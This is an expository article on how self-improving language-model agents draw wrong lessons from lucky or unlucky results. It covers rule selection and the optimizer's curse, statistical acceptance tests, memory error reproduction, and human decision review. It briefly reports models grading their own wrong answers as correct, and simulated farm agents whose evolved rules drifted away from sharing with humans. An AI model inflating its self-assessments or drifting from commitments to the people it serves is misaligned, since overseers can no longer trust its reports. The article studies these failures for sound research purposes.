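Allard and colleagues also tried their method on simulated customer service, where lessons raised the success rate from 36.7% to 38.3% for airline tasks and from 43.3% to 47.5% for retail tasks. In telecommunications, the success rate fell from 30.0% to 28.3%, and the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts fell from 10% to zero. The telecommunications tasks combined many smaller problems, so a stored lesson was less likely to fit. The agent also had to guide a simulated customer whose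 personality and phone settings varied. Allard and colleagues suggest that a lesson could therefore help in one attempt and fail in the next, depending on how the customer responded.

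## Choosing between rules by their scores

It is hard to tell from reading a rule whether it will help, so some pipelines test each proposed rule before keeping it. They usually score the agent with and without the rule on a small set of tasks, and keep the rule if the score is higher with it. They then propose another rule and repeat the test, sometimes hundreds of times and often on the same tasks.

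A useless rule will often pass if the test is whether an agent scores higher with the rule than without it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks with or without the new rule. If a developer tests the agent on 40 tasks with the rule and 40 without, it will score higher with the rule about 45% of the time. A harmful rule that lowers the true success rate to 65% will still pass more than a quarter of the time.

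### The best score is usually too high

Choosing the highest-scoring of many rules adds another error. Suppose a model writes ten rules, and an agent following any of them succeeds on 70% of tasks. A developer scores each rule on 40 separate tasks. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7.2 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true rate, so the chosen rule will appear to succeed on about 81% of tasks. An agent using it will still succeed on 70%, as it would with any of the others.

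The same luck makes the worst of the ten appear to succeed only about 59% of the time. A system that deletes low-scoring lessons can therefore lose good ones.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even when each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to fall short of its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when the error is in its favor. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

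The disappointment is smaller when one option really is better, but it does not disappear. When the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and should still expect to be disappointed by 0.54. *The Optimizer's Curse* originally gave this figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*.

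Smith and Winkler use Bayes' rule to pull each estimate toward what was plausible beforehand. If the developer knows from experience that rules of this kind have true success rates averaging 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, then a score of 81% on 40 tasks implies a true rate of about 73.5%. This adjustment gives the developer a fairer idea of whether the top-scoring rule is worth adopting. It does not change which of the ten rules comes first, because the developer tested each on the same number of tasks.

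The effect appears in prompt optimizers, which keep the best-scoring instructions from those a language model proposes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested one optimizer, MIPROv2, on nearly identical sets of proposals, scored on either 16 or 256 examples. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' questions, the prompts chosen on 16 examples appeared to be 5 points better than the original but were actually 1.6 points worse. Between six and nine candidates typically tied for the best score, and the optimizer kept the first. On another sorting task, TREC, using 256 examples instead of 16 raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

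A developer can avoid inflating the winning rule's score by choosing the rule on one half of the test data and scoring it on the other. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used this method to check whether an optimizer had discarded better prompts than the ones it returned. Choosing and scoring prompts on the same data suggested that it had discarded prompts that were 0.021 better, but the split-data check ruled out a gap larger than 0.011.

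### A constitution evolved from results

A search can also choose a whole constitution by its score. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) looked for the rules that work best in a simulated society. Six language model agents, in two teams of three, spend 40 turns on a six-by-six grid. One team needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. The agents can see only nearby squares. They can gather and deposit resources, send messages, steal or attack. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so harming a rival can improve an agent's own chances of survival.

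Kumar and colleagues scored each society with this formula:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is the average completion of the two building projects, V is the share of agents that survive, and C is the amount of conflict, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of the six agents always die, so V cannot exceed one-third and the maximum score is 0.6.

The search began with a hostile constitution whose rules were to sabotage opponents and hoard resources. A language model received a constitution and its results, then wrote a revised version. Three populations of ten constitutions developed side by side for up to 30 rounds, and every five rounds the best ones spread to the neighboring populations. To save money, Kumar and colleagues ran only two simulations of each candidate.

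The winning constitution had seven rules in order of priority. The first required agents to deposit any resource their team needed before doing anything else. The table compares this constitution with three others, each averaged over ten simulations.

| Constitution | Stability score | Project completion | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Hand-written: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
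| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

Agents with the hand-written rules spent most of their turns talking. One agent carrying wood announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it, reasoning that honesty required sharing information.

The comparison favors the evolved constitution in one respect, because the search reported each constitution's score to the model that revised it. The hand-written rules were general principles that did not mention when to deposit anything. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving the score.

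The optimizer's curse is also a concern, because the search kept the best of about 90 candidates after two simulations each. It was also the most successful of five searches, whose best scores ranged from 0.255 to 0.577. The 0.577 and the 0.556 in the table belong to the same constitution. The lower figure averages ten simulations, but two of those came from the search itself. If those two averaged 0.577, the eight fresh ones averaged:

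(10 × 0.556 − 2 × 0.577) / 8 ≈ 0.551

So the score fell by about 0.026 after the selection. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, though, because the ten scores in the appendix range from 0.550 to 0.570, and two of them therefore can't have averaged 0.577. If all ten simulations were new, the drop was 0.021. Either way, the drop is less than a tenth of the evolved constitution's lead over the hand-written one, so luck in the search explains very little of that lead.

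### When conditions change or the score leaves something out

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, retested the same seven evolved rules in a longer version of the grid game, comparing them with no constitution and with rules the agents proposed and voted on themselves. No agent survived to the end of this version, so the highest possible score was 0.5. The evolved rules averaged 0.458, the agents' own rules 0.319 and no constitution 0.257.

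Selection may have inflated the evolved score a little. According to the appendix, each evolved constitution was the one with the highest average over the same ten simulations used in the comparison. But the worst of the ten evolved results (0.438) was better than the best result with the agents' own rules (0.433).

The evolved rules performed worse when the conditions changed. In a second game, each agent received ten tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally. A search produced rules that agents should contribute all ten tokens and pay to punish anyone who gave less. Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing these rules.

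| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, every contributed token loses value, but the evolved rules still required agents to contribute. Agents writing their own rules could see the multiplier and adapt. The evolved rules had scored well because they worked under the original conditions, so a stricter test under those conditions would not have prevented the problem. In a third game, where agents traded with one another, neither kind of constitution was clearly better than having none.

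Rules can also improve the score at the expense of something it doesn't measure. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated 100 farms run by GPT-6 Luna. Half grew barley and half grew hops, so they had to trade to make beer. Each farm could send its beer to humans or invest it in expansion. In one version, every farm started with the principles of returning at least 50% of its beer to humans and avoiding rotten seeds.

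After each round, the model revised every farm's constitution using recent results, with instructions to preserve existing principles and add new observations. Each farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one principle from scratch, using only the latest round. Over 100 rounds, humans received 13.9% of the beer. The commitment to humans became weaker or conditional, or gave way to advice about growth and seed yields, but it rarely disappeared all at once.

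The way dead farms were replaced also favored selfish farms, even if their constitutions never changed. Forty farms died each round, and farms that had invested more beer in expansion were more likely to take over the vacant places and pass on their constitutions. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the revisions.

Chassang also tried telling farms to refuse trade with partners that did not commit to sharing. This raised the humans' share to 21.6%. A stricter version, which also required partners to be selective about their own trading, raised it to 26.7%, but it blocked so many trades that humans received hardly any more beer in total. In the last 20 rounds, the share averaged about 6% across all three versions. The most successful design let farms share and enforce the norm only while enough others did the same.

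### PACE: betting on each comparison

Statistical tests cannot repair a score that measures the wrong thing, but they can make false acceptances less common. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a test that treats each comparison as a bet. It works as follows:

1. Run the current version of the agent and the proposed version on the same test cases. This way, neither version benefits from getting easier cases.
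2. Ignore every case that both versions get right or both get wrong. In each remaining case, one version wins.
3. Start with an imaginary stake of 1, and bet half of the current total on the proposed version each time. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
4. Accept the change as soon as the total reaches 20. If the cases run out first, reject it.

In symbols, the total E changes after each deciding case according to:

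E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

Here λ, the fraction of the total at stake, is 0.5, and w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Eight straight wins are enough to accept a change (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but seven are not (1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1). With one loss along the way, the proposed version needs ten wins.

The threshold of 20 limits false acceptances to 5% per candidate. If the proposed version is no better, it wins at most half the deciding cases, so the bet is fair at best and the average total cannot rise above 1. If more than one worthless candidate in 20 reached a total of 20, those candidates alone would push the average above 1. The 5% limit holds even though the test checks the total after every case and stops once it reaches 20. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test and stopping at the first significant result would not keep false acceptances to 5%.

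ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed changes to their prompts. The test set had 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether an accepted change had really helped. In the first experiment, the prompt included a harmful instruction, so removing it would bring a large gain. With the usual test, the models accepted an average of three or more changes per search, and 30% to 42% of these brought no improvement. With PACE, they accepted only the one real improvement. The larger model's accuracy rose by an average of 74 points with PACE and 54 with the usual test, but the usual test's results varied so much over five repetitions that this difference could be due to chance.

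In the second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. With the usual test, the models accepted 13 to 21 changes per search, and 72% to 100% of these were false acceptances. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With PACE, each model accepted at most one change across three searches. Results were similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions. All of these models had 3 billion parameters or fewer and came from one 2024 family, so the results are a poor guide to how much accuracy a current agent would lose.

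PACE can also miss real improvements. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that removing it added about 18 points, the usual test captured the full gain and PACE captured 14 points.

Smaller gains are even harder to detect with a stake of one half. A win doesn't fully make up for a loss, so the total tends to grow only if the proposed version wins more than about 63% of the deciding cases. Suppose a new rule raises an agent's success rate from 82% to 84%, and the two versions fail independently. The new version would win only 54% of the deciding cases, and PACE would accept it at most about 11% of the time, however many cases were available. A smaller stake would make such gains detectable, but PACE would then need more wins to accept an obvious improvement.

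The other limit is that the 5% applies to each candidate separately. A developer who tests 100 worthless candidates could expect to accept up to five of them. The guarantee also assumes that the test cases are a fair test of each candidate. If a model writes new rules after seeing how earlier ones did on the same cases, a new rule may fit those cases without helping on others.

### Protecting a whole series of changes

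A stricter approach is to limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the entire search. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) does this with an error budget, and each test uses up part of it. The more changes the system plans to test, the more evidence each one needs.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a compromise called TRUST. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse, so one mistake among many good changes is tolerable. Each acceptance makes more of the error budget available for later tests. A language model also predicts which changes look promising and gives them an easier threshold, but the guarantee holds even if its predictions are wrong. TRUST requires extra evidence when it reuses cases, although Gao and colleagues have no method for calculating from the data how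 much.

The comparison of the tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems. Each search proposed 30 changes and had 200 examples for testing them. The table averages the results across the six combinations of model and task, with five searches for each.

| Acceptance test | False acceptances, as a share of accepted changes | Real improvements accepted | Final gain |
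|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if the score rose | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, first version | None accepted | 0% | 0 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, second version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

Almost half the changes the usual test accepted were worthless or harmful, but it also accepted half of the real improvements. The agents ended up only 1.2 points worse than with TRUST, a difference small enough to be due to chance. PACE beat the usual test only on HotpotQA, one of the two sets of reading questions. The strictest tests were the worst choice here because they rejected nearly everything.

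False acceptances mainly made progress less steady. With the usual test, agents' scores at some point fell an average of 5 points below an earlier peak, compared with less than 0.1 points with TRUST. A temporary drop may not matter in a laboratory search, but it could matter in an agent that people are already using.

TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, the guarantee is only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes will lower the true score by 10 points or more.

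All these tests use the overall score, which can hide a loss on tasks the agent used to solve. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore assess failed and solved tasks separately. Their test requires a large enough gain on failed tasks and only a small average change on solved ones. The gain, minus a margin for measurement error, must also outweigh the largest loss the second condition allows.

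Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and a change would fix a third of those failures. Those fixes would add 10 percentage points to its overall success rate. If performance on the tasks it already solves may shift by up to 5 points, the agent could lose at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points overall. The change would therefore raise the overall rate by at least 6.5 points, before allowing for the margin of error.

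Measuring a new rule's gain on failed tasks requires running the agent on those tasks both with and without the rule, not just rerunning them with the rule and counting the successes. If the export agent could repeat its 38 expected failures with Ellery, about 32 would succeed the second time without any new rule, because Ellery usually works. A developer who had added a useless rule in the meantime might credit it with those successes.

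Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains add up over a series of accepted changes if the measurements meet the paper's conditions. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the error probabilities at each step. The developer needs new reference data after every accepted change, because the old results come from the version of the agent that the change replaced.

This protection makes progress harder to confirm as the agent improves. An agent that solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most 5 points. If the test still allows a 5-point change on the solved tasks, the possible loss is 4.75 points, which leaves almost no room for measurement error. Cai and colleagues offer a second test that measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest possible loss, but confirming very small gains can still require a lot of testing.

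Running time already affects which tests developers use. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, designed a coding agent with an error budget for changes to its own prompts and tools. He left that test out of the agent's live coding trials because it took too long to run.

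## What happens as stored lessons accumulate

Many pipelines have no acceptance test for lessons. ReasoningBank adds every lesson to its store, and each one can affect the runs that produce later lessons. Once the export agent follows the lesson "Use Zanric for the nightly export", all its new results are about Zanric, and so are any lessons a model draws from them.

### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learning by repeating successful actions creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. They named this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, gives the example of a diner who has one bad meal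 at a good restaurant and may never go back to find out that the meal was unusual, whereas a diner who has one good meal at a poor restaurant will probably return and learn that it is poor.

The same thing can happen to an export agent that has no log. Suppose it tries each tool once, and from then on calls whichever has the higher success rate so far. There is a 10% chance that Ellery fails and Zanric works on these first tries, so that Ellery's recorded rate is 0% and Zanric's is 100%. Zanric's rate can never fall to 0% after one success, so the agent will never call Ellery again. After 240 more nights, Zanric's recorded rate will have fallen to just over 60%, close to its true rate, but Ellery's will still be 0%, although its true rate is 84%.

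Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version of this result. If two options compete and the one with the better record gets more trials, the recorded average of each will tend to be too low. An option that starts with good luck gets more trials, which bring its average back toward the truth, while one that starts with bad luck gets fewer. Suppose someone tries two options once each, then gives a third trial to the one that did better, or to option 1 if they tie. The average errors in the recorded success rates are:

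error₁ = −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

error₂ = −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the true rates, and Ellery is option 1. After three runs, Ellery's recorded rate is on average 4.0 percentage points too low, and Zanric's is 1.9 points too low.

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that this effect can occur in the same data as the optimizer's curse, which makes the winning rule's score too high. Giving more trials to promising options biases their averages downward, while picking the winner, or stopping when the results look good, biases the reported average upward.

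The hot stove effect can also occur when an agent chooses an option less often without abandoning it, a case Denrell adds to the theory in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. It is less certain how well the effect describes people's choices, and Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Some language models are at first more likely to repeat a failed action than to avoid it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, mainly because the text of the call was now in their context.

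The damage also depends on how long the agent remembers a failure. If the export agent switched tools after every failure and then forgot the failure, it would call Ellery on 71% of nights and succeed on 77%. An agent that stayed with Zanric because of one stored lesson would succeed on only 60%. Denrell and March likewise found that slower learning or less reliable memory reduces the bias, but also makes people more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

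A less demanding remedy is to retest the rejected option occasionally. If the agent that stuck with Zanric called Ellery one night in 20, it would make 12 such calls in 240 nights. About ten would succeed, which would usually be enough to show the mistake. An agent already using Ellery that retested Zanric equally often would have about three extra failures in those 240 nights. That is far fewer than the extra failures of an agent that stayed with Zanric and never retested Ellery.

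### How old errors get into new lessons

A bad lesson can also keep causing errors after it is deleted. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a process they call error reproduction. A faulty rule leads an agent to act wrongly, and the system stores a record of the run. Deleting the rule doesn't delete that record, so a model that later writes rules from it may still repeat the fault.

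Researchers compared agents that stored the guidance written for each task with agents that discarded it afterward and kept only the records of their runs. After ten rounds of learning, the agents attempted new tasks in ALFWorld (a household simulation) and WebShop (a simulated online store).

| Model and tasks | Success with guidance discarded | Success with guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
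| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing rules was still better than having no memory. Across nine combinations of models and tasks, agents with stored rules succeeded 49.0% of the time on average, compared with about 41% for a basic agent without memory. Agents that stored only the records of their runs did even better, at 53.5%.

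The evidence that errors pass from one rule to the next is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they had read it. In most of the six settings they checked, rules written from runs where agents had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve both the old and new rules mainly on difficult tasks, which would make both look harmful.

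Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, help explain why old errors matter. They studied agents that answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path or identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too. As the store grew, close matches became easier to find, so the agent had more examples to copy, both good and bad.

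When the hospital agent stored all its outputs, it answered 13.0% of questions correctly, compared with 16.9% for an agent that used only a fixed set of correct examples. The corresponding figures for the driving agent were 32.5% and 40.5%. When the agents stored only outputs that passed a check against the correct answer, the hospital agent's figure rose to 38.9% and the driving agent's to 50.9%.

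To test whether stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The agent did better, and when it stored everything, the advantage grew as it completed more tasks. The stored errors were wrong answers to tasks with a known solution, not sound decisions that turned out badly. An agent might copy a lucky success just as closely, but the researchers did not test this.

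Deleting lessons that perform poorly can itself introduce a hot stove effect, since a deleted lesson produces no further results. An agent that succeeds 84% of the time when it follows a certain lesson still has a 7% chance of failing at least twice in the first three uses. Xiong and colleagues required a minimum number of uses before deleting a record for poor results. Deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged those results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

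### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

If early luck affects later lessons, the same agent should end up with different results when it starts again with an empty memory. Ye and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step procedures from successful runs. The benchmarks were WebArena (812 tasks on shopping, map and other websites), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer management software). An agent running on GPT-5-mini went through each benchmark three times with each method. The model that wrote the lessons received the benchmark's score for each task, so mistakes by a language model judge cannot explain the results.

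The benchmarks contain 12 groups of tasks, giving 24 comparisons for the two methods. In 17, success rates varied more between repetitions with memory than without it, and in 11 the standard deviation rose by more than 50%. The repetitions used the same tasks in the same order, so the differences must have begun with chance events, such as the model's random choice of words or a website that failed to load. The wider spread is the study's best evidence that the effects of chance can accumulate, although it does not show that the lessons reflected outcome bias.

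Three repetitions give only a rough measure of variability, and other models did not show the same pattern. When Ye and colleagues ran ReasoningBank on WebArena with GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, variability increased in 12 of 24 comparisons, as we would expect if memory made no difference.

The order of the tasks had a clearer effect. In WebArena's default order, which tends to put easier tasks first, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, but this 1.5-point gain could be due to chance. In two shuffled orders, its success rates were 49.8% and 50.7%, on average about 4.5 points below the 54.8% baseline. Agent Workflow Memory also did worse than no memory in both shuffled orders. On VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank scored slightly higher with shuffled tasks than in the default order.

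Ye and colleagues read some of the stored lessons and concluded that unclear tasks and missing information about the environment were partly to blame. ReasoningBank had not told the lesson writer that the agent could only use a browser, so many lessons recommended programming interfaces the agent could not access. In one task, a user with a jaw-grinding problem asked the agent to "show me something" that could help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in an online store but gave medical advice instead. The resulting lesson, to ask for more details about a patient before giving medical guidance, was useless for shopping.

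Another lesson came from a lucky success. The agent had to check whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a nearby university within an hour, but the map website did not display a route. The agent multiplied the straight-line distance by about 1.3 to allow for roads, then estimated the driving time. It correctly answered yes, and the system stored the method as a fallback. Ye and colleagues found that the method only occasionally gave correct answers on map tasks. Chance seemed to determine whether the system stored the method at all, but the earlier it did, the more often the agent retrieved it.

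There was also a false failure, in which the agent correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00 on a certain day, but the grading software expected "0" and marked the answer wrong. The model then wrote a lesson about looking for missing orders in other accounts. The agent had done nothing wrong, but the failure came from a software bug rather than bad luck.

To address these problems, Ye and colleagues gave the lesson writer the grading criteria, told it which browser actions had failed, and instructed it not to recommend unsupported methods. Together, these changes raised ReasoningBank's success rate by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other. Ye and colleagues say this recovered 31% of the loss, but the same figures give about 44% when the loss is measured against the agent without memory. By either measure, most of the loss remains unexplained, and the agent still did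 worse than it would have without memory. Grading criteria are also often unavailable outside a benchmark.

### Luck and grading errors in the loop

An agent that grades its own work can store wrong answers as successes even when luck plays no part. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

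Asadolahi and colleagues also studied an agent that turned questions into database queries and used its earlier queries as examples. They modeled the share of trusted examples that were wrong, p, as follows:

e = e₀ + κp

next p = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

Here e is the agent's error rate on new questions, and e₀ is what that rate would be if all the trusted examples were correct. The coefficient κ measures how strongly wrong examples raise the error rate. The agent marks a share ℓ of its wrong answers and a share s of its right answers as correct.

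They estimated that e₀ was 32%, κ was 0.38, ℓ was 76% and s was 90%. If all the examples are correct at first, 28% of the newly trusted ones will be wrong. An agent that learns from those will make more errors, so the share rises to 39% in the next round, then 43%, and eventually settles at about 45%. The actual share was 42%, much closer to this prediction than to the 28% expected without feedback.

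Even so, the agent answered 54.0% of questions correctly with this flawed memory and 52.4% without memory. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when the system no longer treated examples as correct if they showed signs of error, such as a query that crashed or returned nothing. These are averages over only two task orders, but they suggest that memory can help on average while its errors reduce the benefit.

The same formula can describe luck in the export example if calling Zanric counts as the error and ℓ and s are the two tools' success rates, 60% for Zanric and 84% for Ellery. Suppose the agent makes many runs in each round, choosing tools in the same proportions as among the previous round's successes. If it starts by calling Zanric half the time, Zanric's share falls to 42%, then 34%, then 27%, and continues toward zero. Luck averages out because Ellery succeeds more often. The database agent cannot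 eliminate its errors this way, because it would get 32% of new questions wrong even with perfect examples.

Luck may not average out over only a few runs. An agent whose only stored success came from Zanric would keep copying it. Xiong, Asadolahi and Wang and their colleagues mainly studied wrong answers and faulty rules, while Ye and colleagues' results mix the effects of luck with those of unclear tasks and grading bugs. None of them assigned results to identical decisions, as Nakayashiki did for a single lesson, and then tracked the effects over many later runs.

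An agent may not revise a lesson even after gathering evidence against it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, gave agents three trading tasks in which a market pattern held, followed by two in which it had changed. They tested nine ways of learning from these tasks, and none reliably adapted to the change. Old lessons may instead lose influence as more lessons accumulate. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents were much less likely to apply an early lesson after ten unrelated tasks than after one, but this forgetting affects good lessons as well as bad ones.

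## Decision-quality review among people

People can avoid learning the wrong lesson from a chance failure by reviewing the decision before they draw conclusions from its result. Decision analysts have long taught managers to do this. Their field, which the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard named in the 1960s, uses probabilities and stated preferences to choose between options.

Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016), in *Decision Quality*, divide a decision into six elements and set a requirement for each. The first is the frame, which defines the problem and what the decision maker has to decide. The others are the alternatives, the information, the values at stake, the reasoning and the commitment to act. Commitment goes beyond the quality of the choice to whether anyone will carry it out.

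SDG's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016), a one-page worksheet from the consulting firm Strategic Decisions Group, has decision makers rate each of the six elements of a decision from 0% to 100% before they act. A rating of 100% means that further improvement wouldn't be worth the time or money, so a manager doesn't need to spend a month researching a minor purchase. The lowest rating sets the quality of the whole decision. For example, carefully comparing two poor options still leads to a poor decision if a better third option was easy to find.

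### Reviewing the bypass operation

Suppose the physician in Baron and Hershey's bypass case had filled in a one-page record the day before the operation, and the patient then died. The odds in the record below come from the original case, and the rest is invented.

| Requirement | What the reviewer asks | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate frame | Did the physician address the right problem? | The aim is to relieve the man's pain and let him work again without shortening his life |
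| Creative alternatives | Did the physician compare several distinct options? | Only two: operate now or don't operate |
| Relevant and reliable information | Did the physician know the main facts and how uncertain they were? | 8% of patients die from the operation; life expectancy is 65 without it and 70 with it |
| Clear values and tradeoffs | What mattered most to the patient? | He would accept some risk of dying to be free of pain |
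| Sound reasoning | Does the choice follow from the other entries? | The operation adds years of life on average and relieves the pain |
| Commitment to action | Was everyone ready to go ahead? | The patient has consented and the surgeon has set a date |

The reviewer can check the reasoning with a short calculation. The man is 55, so he can expect about 10 more years without the operation. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, it offers 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years on average. The operation would still give more years on average at any risk of death below 33%, so the choice didn't depend on the 8% being exactly right. The calculation counts every year equally, but a man who cared most about living through the next two years might reasonably refuse, so the record needs to include his values.

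The weak point is that the physician did not mention drug treatment or a delay as alternatives. This would have been an equal flaw if the man had recovered. A fair lesson would be to compare the nonsurgical treatments before the next operation. The death alone is no reason to stop recommending bypass surgery to similar patients, although it adds one case to the hospital's figures on how often such patients die.

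Without the record, the reviewer would have to rely on the physician's memory. *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, a 1976 report by Fischhoff, includes an experiment in which volunteers estimated the probability that various answers to general knowledge questions were correct. About an hour later, some of them saw the correct answers and tried to recall their estimates. They recalled 53% exactly, compared with 66% for those who had not seen the answers. In 72% of their errors, they remembered giving the correct answer a higher probability than they had. A physician who has just lost a patient may likewise remember having had more doubts than the record shows.

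### Warnings and alternative explanations

A simpler remedy would be to tell reviewers about hindsight bias and ask them to avoid it. Fischhoff tried this with 109 volunteers, who saw 27 questions with the correct answers circled and had to respond as they would have without seeing the answers. One group received only these instructions. A second group was also told that their responses were extremely important and to work as hard as they could. A third group read a description of the bias with a worked example and advice to consider how the wrong answer might have seemed right.

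| Group | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Did not know the answer | 52.6% |
| Knew the answer | 62.2% |
| Knew the answer and had to try hard | 61.8% |
| Knew the answer and read about the bias | 63.1% |

The warning made no useful difference. The three informed groups are directly comparable, but the figure for people who did not know the answers comes from an earlier experiment in the same report. The bias was greatest for the most surprising answers. In the earlier experiment, people who did not know Aladdin's nationality gave "Chinese", the correct answer, a probability of 13%. Those who had seen the answer thought they would have given it 32%.

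Warning people about hindsight bias also made little difference in a mock legal case. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the community blog LessWrong, describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Of the participants who knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, compared with 56% of those who were also told to avoid hindsight bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff likewise concludes that warnings do little, and suggests that helping people reconstruct how things looked beforehand might work better.

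One way to reduce reviewers' hindsight bias is to have them explain how events could have gone differently. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) asked people who knew a study's result to consider how they would have explained the opposite result. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. FORRT lists a successful replication of the experiment that measured the bias, which does not confirm that the remedy works.

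*Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Faust and colleagues, 1988) tested a similar exercise on 194 neuropsychologists. All read the same case history and estimated the probability of each of three diagnoses. Some first learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct, and some had to write a reason why each of the three might be right. Among those who had learned the "correct" diagnosis, fewer showed hindsight bias if they had written reasons.

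Fischhoff's third group had received much the same advice, and it did not help them. The neuropsychologists had to write their reasons down, which may be why the exercise worked for them, although the materials and participants also differed. A reviewer of the bypass case could likewise use only the record to write down one reason to expect the man to survive and one to expect him to die. But these experiments measured probability estimates, and none tested whether writing reasons would also reduce outcome bias.

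### Comparing decisions and hiding results

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, found that people gave more weight to results when they compared two decisions side by side. The researchers had expected the comparison to draw attention to how people made the decisions. In one of the five experiments, participants evaluated someone who had acted fairly but brought about a bad result, someone who had acted selfishly but brought about a good one, or both together. Those who evaluated only one person were less biased. In another experiment, participants recommended how much money to give investment managers, and they were again less biased when they judged each manager separately.

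Drawing attention to intentions before revealing the results helped people who compared both cases, so the order in which reviewers learn about intentions and results may matter more than whether they see one case or two. But Sezer and colleagues studied fair and selfish intentions, and their finding may not apply to decision quality, because a physician can mean well and still decide badly.

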